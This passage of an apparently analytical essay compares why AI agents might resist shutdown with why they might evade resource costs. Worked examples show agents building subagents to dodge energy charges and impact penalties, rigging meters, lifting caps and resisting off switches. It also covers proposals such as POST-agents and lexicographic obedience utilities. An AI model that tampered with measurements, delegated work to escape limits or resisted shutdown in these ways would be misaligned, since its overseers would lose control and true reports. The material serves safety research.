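| Hedonistic | 50 | 200 | Deletes it |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Either |
| Realistic | 50 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. It might rewrite its code to run faster, but in every situation it actually reaches, the new code still chooses optimal actions by its original objective. The ideal agent of the earlier sections is realistic in this sense because it predicts the effects of its actions and ranks them by its present objective. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise utility moment by moment, as in reinforcement learning, may be hedonistic instead.

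A realistic agent also resists changes that its designers want. Suppose they decide to raise the price of energy from 2 per unit to 4. The agent would then use only 6.25 units, which its present objective values at 37.5 instead of 50, so it would give up as much as 12.5 to stop them. If they wanted to lower the price to 1 instead, it would use all 100 units and end up with 0 by the same measure, so it would resist the price cut more strongly than the rise, giving up as much as 50 to prevent it.

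The agent doesn't protect a cost term that makes no difference to its choices. At a cost of 0.5 per unit, it uses all 100 units with or without the term, so it loses nothing by deleting the term. It would have a reason to keep the term only if it might later have access to more than 400 units, the most it would want to use at that cost.

The theorem also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend directly on the changes it makes to itself. A penalty for the energy a robot uses to climb stairs fits this assumption, but a penalty for the agent's own computation may not, because rewriting the agent's code changes how much computation it uses. The agent would still compare the two futures by its present objective, but the proof doesn't cover penalties that depend directly on self-modification.

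### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the idea that a rational agent must protect its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The usual argument for protecting a goal relies only on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

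Southan posted *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, where a critic answered with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues reply that she fails to paint the wall only after she has stopped wanting to, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

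The critic's view describes the ideal agent better. An agent that maximises expected utility gives the wall's final colour the same weight whether or not it will still care about the wall tomorrow. If it counted results only while it still had the goal, it would have a different objective, and would have no reason to protect or delete its cost term. Southan says in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and that the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do. The paper argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to drop its goal. That matters for claims about every possible rational agent, and Thorstad cites the paper among several challenges to such claims. But this argument doesn't give an agent that already subtracts energy costs a motive to stop.

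### Limits that aren't part of the objective

An agent's objective gives it no reason to keep a restraint outside that objective. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Stuart Armstrong, considers an agent that wants paperclips but accepts any plan with high enough expected utility. If turning itself into a maximiser is a simple way to reach that level, the agent may well do so.

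A commenter on the post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer who is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips. She takes part in a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her standard. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, because she will then hold out for the 10 and can expect 9.

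Sally's objective counts every paperclip and doesn't include her rule about settling for 9. Another commenter argues that an agent will ignore any such rule if it can, but that the problem disappears if the rule is part of the utility function. If Sally gained no utility from a tenth paperclip, her expected utility would be 8.5 either way, and she would have no reason to change. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example. Designers often make a learning agent explore by trying actions that don't look best. This lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the feature.

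Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a lazy AI wouldn't mind modifying itself to "cure" its laziness, provided there was a sufficiently lazy way to do it. This is plausible if the laziness is a habit that training has added to an objective that doesn't include effort. It doesn't follow for a realistic agent whose objective subtracts the true cost of effort, since that agent would count the resulting effort against the cure.

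Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could train an AI to have such an objective. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an international project that penalises an AI in training whenever it works harder than a problem requires. They predict that this would change the AI only superficially. They argue that an AI that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder, and they expect the simpler structure to prevail as the AI becomes more capable. They present this prediction as a lesson from past research on the problem and do not offer a proof.

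### Getting someone else to do the work

The other argument applies even to an agent that keeps its cost term. A very lazy person could still be dangerous if they had an easy way to create a hard-working servant, because the servant could do all the work from then on. This could happen even if the person doesn't hate work, as long as creating the servant is about as easy as doing the job.

Suppose the energy charge covers only the units the agent uses itself. The agent spends 4 units building a helper, which lowers its utility by 8. The helper then uses the other 96 units to produce results worth about 196. The agent's net utility is about 188, compared with 50 if it does the work itself. Delegating scores higher because the objective leaves out the helper's energy, not because the agent has changed or misread its objective.

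The agent's easiest way to build a helper might be to copy itself. The copy would also subtract a penalty for its own energy use from its utility. If the copy did the work itself, it would stop at 25 units of energy, with results worth 100. The original agent would get 92, after subtracting 8 for making the copy.

If the resource cost counts every unit, whoever uses it, building the helper no longer gives the agent an advantage. The cost then includes the helper's energy as well as the 4 units it took to build it, so the agent could get at most 42, which is less than it gets by working alone.

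A charge on resources restrains an agent less as the agent becomes more capable, even if it has no helper. When people say they have no vast ambitions, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether they would consider wiping out malaria if they had a reliable genie. Someone who dislikes effort may still want large changes that require little effort, and a more capable agent can achieve more with the same effort. If the energy agent learned to get twice as much from the same energy, so that x units yielded 40√x, it would use all 100 units even with the charge still at 2 per unit.

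### Closing one loophole at a time

Designers could extend the charge whenever they notice a gap, but alignment researchers expect the agent to turn to what they call the *nearest unblocked strategy*. When a penalty rules out an agent's best plan, its next choice is often a very similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover.

The standard example is an AI meant to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts designing a new one. When they penalise drugging people at all, it plans to pay humans to drug people instead.

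The coffee robot could respond to a penalty on energy use in the same way. If the penalty counts only energy from its own battery, the robot can ride on a cleaning trolley. If it counts the energy used by every machine in the building, the robot can ask a visitor to carry the coffee upstairs. If it also counts human effort, the designers have to decide how much of a visitor's effort during the day to attribute to the robot.

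The pattern depends on the agent having more options than its designers can list. In noughts and crosses, a designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them works just like the centre. A penalty on energy use would be equally safe if all the energy came from one store and the penalty applied to every unit drawn from it. It is unclear whether any real resource is that easy to count.

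In an online exchange about Yudkowsky's cauldron example, one participant suggested penalising the AI for the extra energy it consumed or the extra entropy (roughly, disorder) it created, since destructive plans usually need a lot of energy. A respondent raised two objections. First, entropy rises all the time without the AI's help, so a penalty on total entropy might lead the AI to put out the stars. Designers could avoid this by comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, but that baseline is hard to define. The second objection, which the respondent considered fatal, was that an AI could rearrange the whole world without increasing entropy much. It might even offset the entropy it created by preventing some that would have arisen anyway.

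In another exchange, someone proposed telling an AI to answer a question using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours. Others replied that the AI could use that energy to create a new agent that did the work and brought back the answer. But if the limit also counted everything that followed from the AI's actions, even a tiny action would exceed it, because its effects eventually involve far more energy. The designer has to draw a boundary somewhere between counting only the energy the AI uses directly and counting all the energy its actions eventually affect.

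*Tackling the subagent problem*, a later post by Armstrong, lists restrictions that an AI can evade by creating a powerful subagent, another agent that works towards its goal. One of these restrictions is a cap on the use of negentropy (roughly, the capacity to do useful work). Banning subagents would require defining them, and if the definition were imperfect, the AI would have an incentive to build something that falls just outside it.

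These objections show that a charge on energy doesn't prevent every kind of harm, but not all of them describe an AI evading the charge. An AI that rearranges the world using very little energy is economising, as the charge encourages it to. Only the AI that hands the work to a new agent avoids the charge without saving energy.

### Subagents and impact penalties

Researchers have studied delegation in more detail for *impact penalties*, which are meant to stop an AI from changing the world too much. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's objective as

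U = u − μR

Here u is the utility of the task, R is the AI's impact on the world, and μ is the weight on impact. An energy charge has the same form, with energy use in place of R and its weight λ in place of μ. They recommend putting an upper bound on u so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how designers might find the right μ. One method is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower μ until it does something useful. They warn that the AI's behaviour may jump straight from harmless to dangerous. The energy example shows how a helper can cause this. At a price of 50 per unit, building the helper costs 200, which is more than its results are worth, so the agent works alone and uses only 0.04 units. Once the price falls below about 48.5, the helper becomes the better choice and total use jumps to 100 units, so designers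 who lowered the price gradually would never see the agent use a moderate amount.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through the problem in a grid world. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. A red button stands for impact on the world. The penalty depends on how much easier it has become for the robot to press the red button than if the robot had stayed where it was, regardless of whether anyone presses it.

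The robot starts eight moves from the red button. A short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, so the robot would incur a penalty by taking it. With a discount factor of 0.95, being able to press the red button in eight moves is worth about 0.66, and being able to press it in one move is worth 0.95, so the penalty there is 0.29 times μ. If μ is high, the robot does better by taking a long detour.

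It does better still by building a subagent:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs, so that the subagent can't yet affect anything.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing as long as the robot is heading for the red button, and otherwise to go to the blue one.
3. It gives the subagent legs and stays where it is.
4. The subagent takes the short corridor. The robot is still eight moves from the red button, so the penalty is zero.

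The program in step 2 keeps the penalty at zero during construction. The penalty depends on what would happen if the robot went for the red button, and in that case the subagent would stand still and change nothing.

The robot has to give up some control for this to work. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the robot could get the red button pressed in one move, and the penalty would apply. The subagent would also have to take the long way round if the only short route crossed the red button, because the robot would incur the penalty as the subagent approached the button.

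Some versions of the penalty work better. Suppose the penalty applies when the robot becomes *less* able to press the red button, and the only available legs are its own. If it gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the button and incurs the penalty. But it incurs no penalty if the subagent obeys its orders, because it can then order the subagent to press the button.

Armstrong considers adding the subagent's own abilities to the penalty, but this requires a way to identify subagents. The robot could get the same result by rolling a boulder onto the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. The robot might not even need a second object, because if it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could pass beside the red button without a penalty.

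Unlike this penalty, an energy charge depends on what the agent uses rather than what it could do, so the agent couldn't lower it by tying its own legs. But a charge based only on the agent's own use has the same loophole as a penalty based only on the robot's own abilities.

### Can a charge protect itself?

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment accepts that designers probably can't specify a penalty for thinking without leaving loopholes. For example, it is hard to penalize an agent for the thinking of every helper and successor it creates without also penalizing it for all future human thinking. But finding a loophole takes thought. Even a flawed penalty might therefore keep the agent from finding one, because an agent penalized for thinking tends to act on the first plan that is good enough.

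Suppose one plan in 100 avoids the charge, and the agent would accept any such plan. If it also accepts the best fifth of the remaining plans, the first acceptable plan it finds avoids the charge about 5% of the time. If a higher charge for thinking leads the agent to accept the best two-fifths, this falls to about 2.5%. If thinking were free, the agent would search until it found the best plan, which would probably be one that avoided the charge.

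A commenter asked whether the agent would simply build a copy of itself without the resource cost, since it wants only its own thinking to be efficient. Kinniment answered that the argument was about exactly this kind of escape. The resource cost doesn't rule it out, but makes the agent less likely to look for it.

Kinniment also warns that the protection lasts only while the agent is charged for thinking. Once the agent escapes the charge, it goes back to searching for the best possible plan. If it has a 2.5% chance of escaping at each decision, it will more likely than not have escaped after 28 decisions, and after 100 the probability is about 92%. A partial escape reduces the charge, which makes the next escape more likely, so the agent's behaviour could change suddenly. Designers would need a very low chance of escape per decision, a limited number of decisions or some other safeguard.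 Kinniment doesn't expect a simple version of the idea to work in real agents.

The argument is also weaker if the agent knows what an escape would be worth. In the energy example, a helper raises the agent's net utility from 50 to 188. If the agent knew that one candidate plan in 100 involved such a helper, examining another plan would be worth at least 1.38 on average. It would keep looking unless examining each plan reduced its utility by more than that. The charge is therefore most effective at keeping the agent from finding loopholes that it doesn't suspect or that would gain it little.

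### Altering the meter

So far, the charge has depended on how much energy the agent, or whoever the charge covers, actually used. Now suppose the objective subtracts 2 for each unit that a meter shows, and the agent can fix the meter at zero by giving up 5. It then uses all 100 units and nets 200 − 5 = 195, compared with 50 if it leaves the meter alone. The agent would give up as much as 150 to tamper with the meter.

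If the objective subtracts 2 for each unit of energy the agent actually uses, the meter is only a source of information. Rigging it to read zero would lower the agent's utility by 5 without reducing the energy penalty, leaving the agent with at most 45. The agent might even benefit from repairing a faulty meter if it needed the readings to know when to stop.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent won't replace its objective, but that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that alters the chess program to report wins it hasn't earned. Likewise, an agent penalized according to a meter can keep its objective and change the meter readings the objective uses, as some real AI systems have done with timers.

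A penalty can depend on a particular measuring device even if its designers didn't intend that. Armstrong and Levinstein's AI estimates its own impact using a part of itself that predicts the future, and they worry about what would happen if the AI modified that part. They are only partly reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future versions have low impact too. If the designers defined the penalty as whatever "that box over there" outputs, the AI could physically alter the box. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want to define the correct prediction abstractly, without referring to any particular device.

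The risk of being caught reduces the motive to tamper but may not remove it. Suppose the operator has a 50% chance of noticing and, if so, shuts the agent down before it starts work. Tampering is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 5 = 95, still more than the 50 the agent expects without tampering. The operator would need to catch it at least 72.5% of the time to remove the motive.

### Lifting a cap

Unlike a resource cost, an imposed limit isn't part of the agent's objective. Suppose energy still costs 2 per unit, every unit counts, and someone else caps the agent's use. Without the cap, the agent would choose 25 units, so the cap changes its choice only if it is below 25.

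| Cap (units) | Net utility under the cap | Gain from lifting the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 50 | 0 |
| 16 | 48 | 2 |
| 9 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |

With a cap of 16 units, the agent has done most of what is worth doing by the time it reaches the cap, so it would give up less than 2 in utility to lift it. With a cap of 1 unit, it would give up as much as 32. A cap of zero would reduce its utility by 50, the same loss as a shutdown before it starts work.

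The cost term makes the agent more willing to accept a cap. Without the cost, the agent would want all 100 units, and lifting a cap of 16 would be worth 120 instead of 2. A designer can therefore make an agent more likely to respect a cap by giving it an objective that leaves it wanting little more than the cap allows.

A cost term also removes the agent's reason to acquire more energy, as long as it counts every unit. At a cost of 2 per unit, the agent leaves 75 of its 100 units unused, so it gains nothing from having another. If energy has only an opportunity cost, the agent uses all 100 units and would gain about 1 in utility from one more.

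### Why a higher price can backfire

A designer who wants an agent to use less might raise the price. If the charge counts every unit, this works. If the agent can fix a meter at zero for 5, a higher price only adds to what it gains by doing so:

| Price per unit | Net utility if it leaves the meter alone | Net utility if it fixes the meter at zero | Gain from tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 195 | 195 | 0 |
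| 1 | 100 | 195 | 95 |
| 2 | 50 | 195 | 145 |
| 4 | 25 | 195 | 170 |
| 10 | 10 | 195 | 185 |

The size of a charge therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will try to evade it. At a price of 2 on every unit, the agent pays 50 and would be worse off if it deleted the charge. A cap of 16 units lowers its utility by only 2, yet it would remove the cap if doing so lowered its utility by less than that. An agent has a motive to evade a cost when the charge doesn't cover all the use its designer intended, when the charge is based on a reading the agent can change, or when someone else's limit keeps it from using as much as it would choose.

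## Do the higher stakes explain why shutdown resistance is more widely expected?

The strongest version of the stakes explanation is that a shutdown threatens the agent's whole continuation value, while a cost usually takes only part of it. No energy price or cap can take more from the agent with 100 units than an early shutdown does, because the agent can always use no energy and get 0. This holds unless the agent loses utility just by running.

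The size of the stakes matters because an agent usually has to give something up to interfere. Suppose it can get around any obstacle by giving up 5 in utility. Cutting the risk of an early shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 20 to it, so it interferes. Lifting a cap of 16 units is worth only 2, so it leaves the cap alone. If most real obstacles resemble these two, agents will resist shutdown more often than they evade resource costs. The gap also widens with patience, since Thornley proves that a more patient agent will give up more to influence its shutdown button.

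### Varying the stake and the source

In those two examples, someone other than the agent imposes the obstacle. The next table also includes penalties in the agent's own objective that apply to every unit of energy.

| What the agent faces | Source | Utility at stake | Most it would give up to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of a 26th unit of energy | Its own objective | 2 | Nothing |
| A price of 10 per unit, compared with free energy | Its own objective | 190 | Nothing |
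| A risk of shutdown after 16 units, which it can cut from 0.5 to 0.1 | An operator | 2 | 0.8 |
| A risk of shutdown before it starts, which it can cut from 0.5 to 0.1 | An operator | 50 | 20 |
| A cap of 16 units | Someone else | 2 | 2 |
| A cap of 1 unit | Someone else | 32 | 32 |

The largest stake in the table gives the agent no reason to delete the charge. At a price of 10 per unit, the agent nets 10, while an agent with the same task and no charge would score 200. But if the first agent deleted the charge and used all 100 units, its present objective would value the result at 200 − 1,000 = −800, and a higher price would give it a stronger reason to keep the charge.

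But a small stake can be enough to make an agent resist shutdown. After 16 units the agent has only 2 left to gain, yet if it gives up 0.5 to reduce the risk of shutdown, it still gains 0.3 overall.

A cap can also matter more than a threat of shutdown. Lifting the cap of 1 unit is worth 32, while reducing the risk of an early shutdown is worth 20. The cap is certain, however, and the risk is only partly reduced. Preventing a certain shutdown would be worth 50, so reducing the risk is worth more than lifting the cap only if the agent can cut the probability of shutdown by more than 64 percentage points.

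Whether the agent has a motive to resist therefore depends on the source of the loss, while the size of the loss determines how much the agent will give up to avoid it. A metered charge is an exception, because it is part of the objective but the agent still has a motive to change the meter reading.

### Charging the agent for resistance

Designers could try to offset the stake by penalising resistance. A penalty of 30 stops the agent from reducing its shutdown risk when the reduction is worth only 20. Suppose the task's reward doubles, so that x units of energy yield 40√x. The agent uses all 100 units and nets 400 − 200 = 200. The same reduction in risk is now worth 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the agent resists and still gains 50 after the penalty.

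An energy charge only has to exceed the value of the next unit of energy, so a charge of 2 can limit the energy use of an agent whose work is worth 50. A penalty on resistance has to exceed everything the agent could still gain by running, multiplied by how much resistance reduces the risk of shutdown. Designers who don't know how much a future agent could gain can't tell how large to make the penalty.

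Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what such an incentive would require. In their model, a human tells a robot to shut down or stay on. They assume that the robot's ranking of tasks doesn't depend on whether it shuts down, and that its preference between shutting down and staying on doesn't depend on the task, so its utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that the robot obeys both instructions, whatever the tasks, only if the shutdown part is higher for being off after "shut down" and higher for being on after "stay on".

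Suppose the robot gets a bonus B for obeying, which has the same effect as a penalty of B for disobeying. B must exceed the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If each job is worth 50, B must exceed 50 if the robot could do one job by refusing to stop, 150 if it could do three, and 5,000 if it could do a hundred.

Designers might make B infinite, since the number of jobs has no obvious limit. But this would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 50 is no larger than infinity plus 10. As long as the robot obeys, it would value a good job no more than a bad one.

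Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a *lexicographic* utility, in which the robot first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only when they tie. This gives up the Archimedean property, which says that enough copies of a small gain always add up to more than any given large one. As a result, no number of completed jobs can make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction.

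A robot might fail to learn such a ranking from examples. If the record of people's choices omits the instructions they had given, the robot learns to prefer whichever state, on or off, they chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build in the first level and let the robot learn only the second.

Strict priorities also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that gives absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But in their model the robot only chooses whether to obey. If it could also change the probability that its off switch would work later, and ranked that probability first, it would give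 up all 50 units of utility to cut the chance of a fault from one in a million to one in two million.

### Removing the stake

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes removing the agent's preference for a longer life. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent might prefer more paperclips to fewer when comparing two lives of the same length, but it has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, however good or bad either is.

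Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and as lacking a preference if it picks at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single utility function fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint. Thornley's second theorem rules the pattern out by assuming complete preferences. POST drops that assumption, so unlike utility indifference, it doesn't need a payment that exactly balances the two outcomes.

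Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between a certain short life and a certain long one, because it always gives every length of life some probability. If it gave a length zero probability, no later evidence could raise that probability. Resisting shutdown therefore only shifts probability from one length to another. This is his answer to the concern that a POST-agent might choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

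The proposal also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel selects won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent is *neutral*, meaning that it takes an option that is better for at least one length of life and no worse for any other, whatever the probabilities of the different lengths.

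Suppose the energy agent can cut its risk of an early shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 by giving up 12:

| | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if someone shuts it down early | 0 | −12 |
| Utility if no one does | 50 | 38 |
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility | 25 | 33 |

An agent that maximises expected utility resists, because resisting has an expected utility of 33 and leaving the button alone has 25. A neutral agent compares the two options only within each of the first two rows. Leaving the button alone is better in both, so it doesn't resist. It would make the same choice if its work were worth 50 million, or if resisting reduced its utility by only 0.01.

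The proposal therefore relies on a marginal cost to prevent resistance. If resisting were free, neutrality wouldn't rule it out. Thornley argues that resistance nearly always uses some time, energy or computation that the agent could have spent on its goal, but discusses two exceptions:

- **Accidental resistance.** A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the off switch because that is the best site. Designers can guard against this by providing several ways to shut the agent down.
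- **Survival as evidence.** If an agent resists and survives, it may conclude that it is powerful and will make many more paperclips. Resisting can then look better in the case where it has a long life. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little into resisting, because surviving on little effort is even stronger evidence of power.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train such agents in grid worlds. The agent receives less reward when it repeats a length of life it has already chosen. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random. The agents learned to vary the length of their lives and to pursue their goals well within each length.

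Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to language models. They then tested the models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could pay to influence when it shut down, which a fully neutral agent would never do. The training reduced the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for the Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the Llama model.

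### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST imposes a "safety tax": it makes agents safer by making them worse at their work. Suppose an agent in a grid world can collect 1 coin in a short life or 2 coins in a long one, and can press a button to get the long life. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2 coins, while a POST-agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long life offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the POST-agent would average 50.5.

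Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss. It compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of the same length, so the POST-agent gets a perfect score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise this limitation.

Thorstad compares the POST-agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But the user probably prefers the long life with more coins, so Thorstad's objection about lost performance still stands.

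One of Thornley's examples shows how large the loss can be. An agent can add $1 to its user's bank account by working or $2 by stealing. If it survives to the next step, it adds another $100. The chance that it is shut down before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Working yields $100 on average and stealing only $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether the agent is shut down early or survives.

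Thornley replies that people can still shut this agent down and retrain it to give stealing a lower utility. How much that helps depends on how much harm the agent does first. The loss also doesn't affect every long-term plan. With some further assumptions, a neutral agent will give up $1 now to gain $3 later, because it acts as if it can't change its chances of surviving.

### How many goals shutdown obstructs

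A rival explanation is that shutdown gets in the way of almost any unfinished goal, so people can expect resistance without knowing what the agent wants. Whether an agent will evade a resource cost, by contrast, depends on what the cost covers and how it is measured.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes the idea of breadth precise by identifying which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is best in three cases out of four. The paper shows that similar symmetries arise in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't choose optimally, as long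 as changing their goals can redirect their choices.

These results cover all possible goals, although training makes some more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit an agent's training. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level, since both goals would have produced the same behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal.

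Now suppose the agent is somewhere new, where it can shut down or carry on, and that it can't reach any state it visited in training. Its training then places no limits on how its goal rewards the states it can reach. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a goal for which shutdown is best. For example, the off state gives a reward of 50 once, and another state gives 1 at every step the agent spends there. With γ = 0.95, staying in that state forever is worth 20, so the agent shuts down.
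2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down is now worth 1 and staying on is worth 50 × 20 = 1,000, so the agent stays on.
3. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because neither state appeared in it. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on.
4. The reverse isn't always true. If the off state gives 5 and the other state 10, staying on is worth 200 before the swap and 100 after it, so the agent stays on either way.

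If the agent can keep returning to any of n states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour staying on, which is at least 90% when n is 9.

The agent must also be patient enough for repeated visits to count for more than a single one. Suppose it reaches the other state three steps later than it could have reached the off state, and then stays there. With γ = 0.95, its visits are worth about 17 immediate ones, but with γ = 0.5 they are worth only a quarter of one, so the swap may not work.

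Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, which excludes an agent that loses utility just by running. Their argument partly overlaps with the stakes explanation. The swap works because an agent that stays on can collect the same reward repeatedly, and those repeated rewards make up its continuation value.

### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. Even if they have never seen one before, their experience makes walking away the most likely choice. Similarly, an AI model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to obey shutdown requests may also obey them in new situations.

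This assumption and the complete break between training and the new situation are among the simplifications Krakovna and Kramar hope later work will relax. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study new situations that are very similar to a familiar one. They prove that if every policy within some margin of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a similar enough environment, policies within half that margin shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps.

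This result doesn't cover policies that "play dead". A tiny change to the environment can add a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave, and an agent that goes there may never shut down. With that exception, Gunter and colleagues support Thorstad's view that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but only when those situations are similar enough to the original ones. They don't rule out the resistance that Krakovna and Kramar describe in a completely unfamiliar situation.

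Thorstad objects to the instrumental argument on the grounds that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and harm others. A partial reply is that an ideal agent's utility function already weighs its goals against each other, so all that matters is whether it ranks running above being off. But this doesn't establish which one it ranks higher. Thorstad adds that arguments about existential risk depend on agents resisting shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so fewer goals favour resistance in those situations.

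*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a form of the instrumental argument but accepts part of this criticism. It says that theorems that make substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the claim that seeking power serves a wide range of goals. According to the paper, the argument should predict behaviour better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore a weaker guide to what an agent would do to gain a few more steps before shutdown.

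Thorstad challenges Thornley's first theorem by arguing that an agent's preferences can change once someone asks it to stop. For example, a dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when its owner tells it to. Once asked to stop, an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had interfered with the button, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The bonus that Benavoli and colleagues propose, which depends on the instruction, is a simple model of such a preference.

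Thornley gives further reasons why designers may fail to train an agent to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The designers may reward the wrong behaviour, they can't check what the agent has learned, and the agent may start working against them during training. Thorstad responds to the general worry by arguing that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want and still care enough to stop after an urgent warning.

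In the penalty example, an agent that values obedience at 30 will obey if resisting would gain it 20, but not if resisting would gain it 80. A valuable enough task will outweigh any fixed weight on obedience. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest if the agent gives more weight to a request when the danger is greater.

### Comparing five goals

To compare the three explanations, suppose five agents with different goals each have 100 units of energy available at a price of 2 per unit. Using x units yields results worth a√x, where a is different for each agent and higher for more valuable tasks. The table shows how much each agent would gain by avoiding a shutdown that was otherwise certain to happen before it started work, lifting a cap of 16 units, deleting a charge on every unit, or giving up 5 to hold a meter at zero.

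| a | Units it would choose | Avoiding shutdown | Lifting the cap | Deleting the charge | Fixing the meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | None | 33 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | None | 67 |
| 12 | 9 | 18 | 0 | None | 97 |
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 0 | None | 123 |
| 20 | 25 | 50 | 2 | None | 145 |

Shutdown resistance is more widely expected than resistance to the cap because more agents have a reason for it. All five agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, but only the last wants more energy than the cap allows. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can therefore be more confident that it will resist shutdown than that it will lift the cap.

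The last two columns differ because of what the charge is based on, not because of breadth. Whatever its goal, each agent would leave the charge in place if it were based on true energy use. If it were based on a meter reading, each would rig the meter and gain more by doing so than by avoiding shutdown. People therefore need to know how designers wrote the charge and whether the agent can alter the meter to predict cost evasion, but they can usually predict a motive to resist shutdown just from knowing that the agent has worthwhile work left and can affect the switch.

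Once an agent has a motive to resist shutdown, the size of its stake explains how much resistance to expect. If an agent must give up 10 units of utility to resist, the first two agents accept shutdown and the other three resist.

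## What do experiments on AI systems show?

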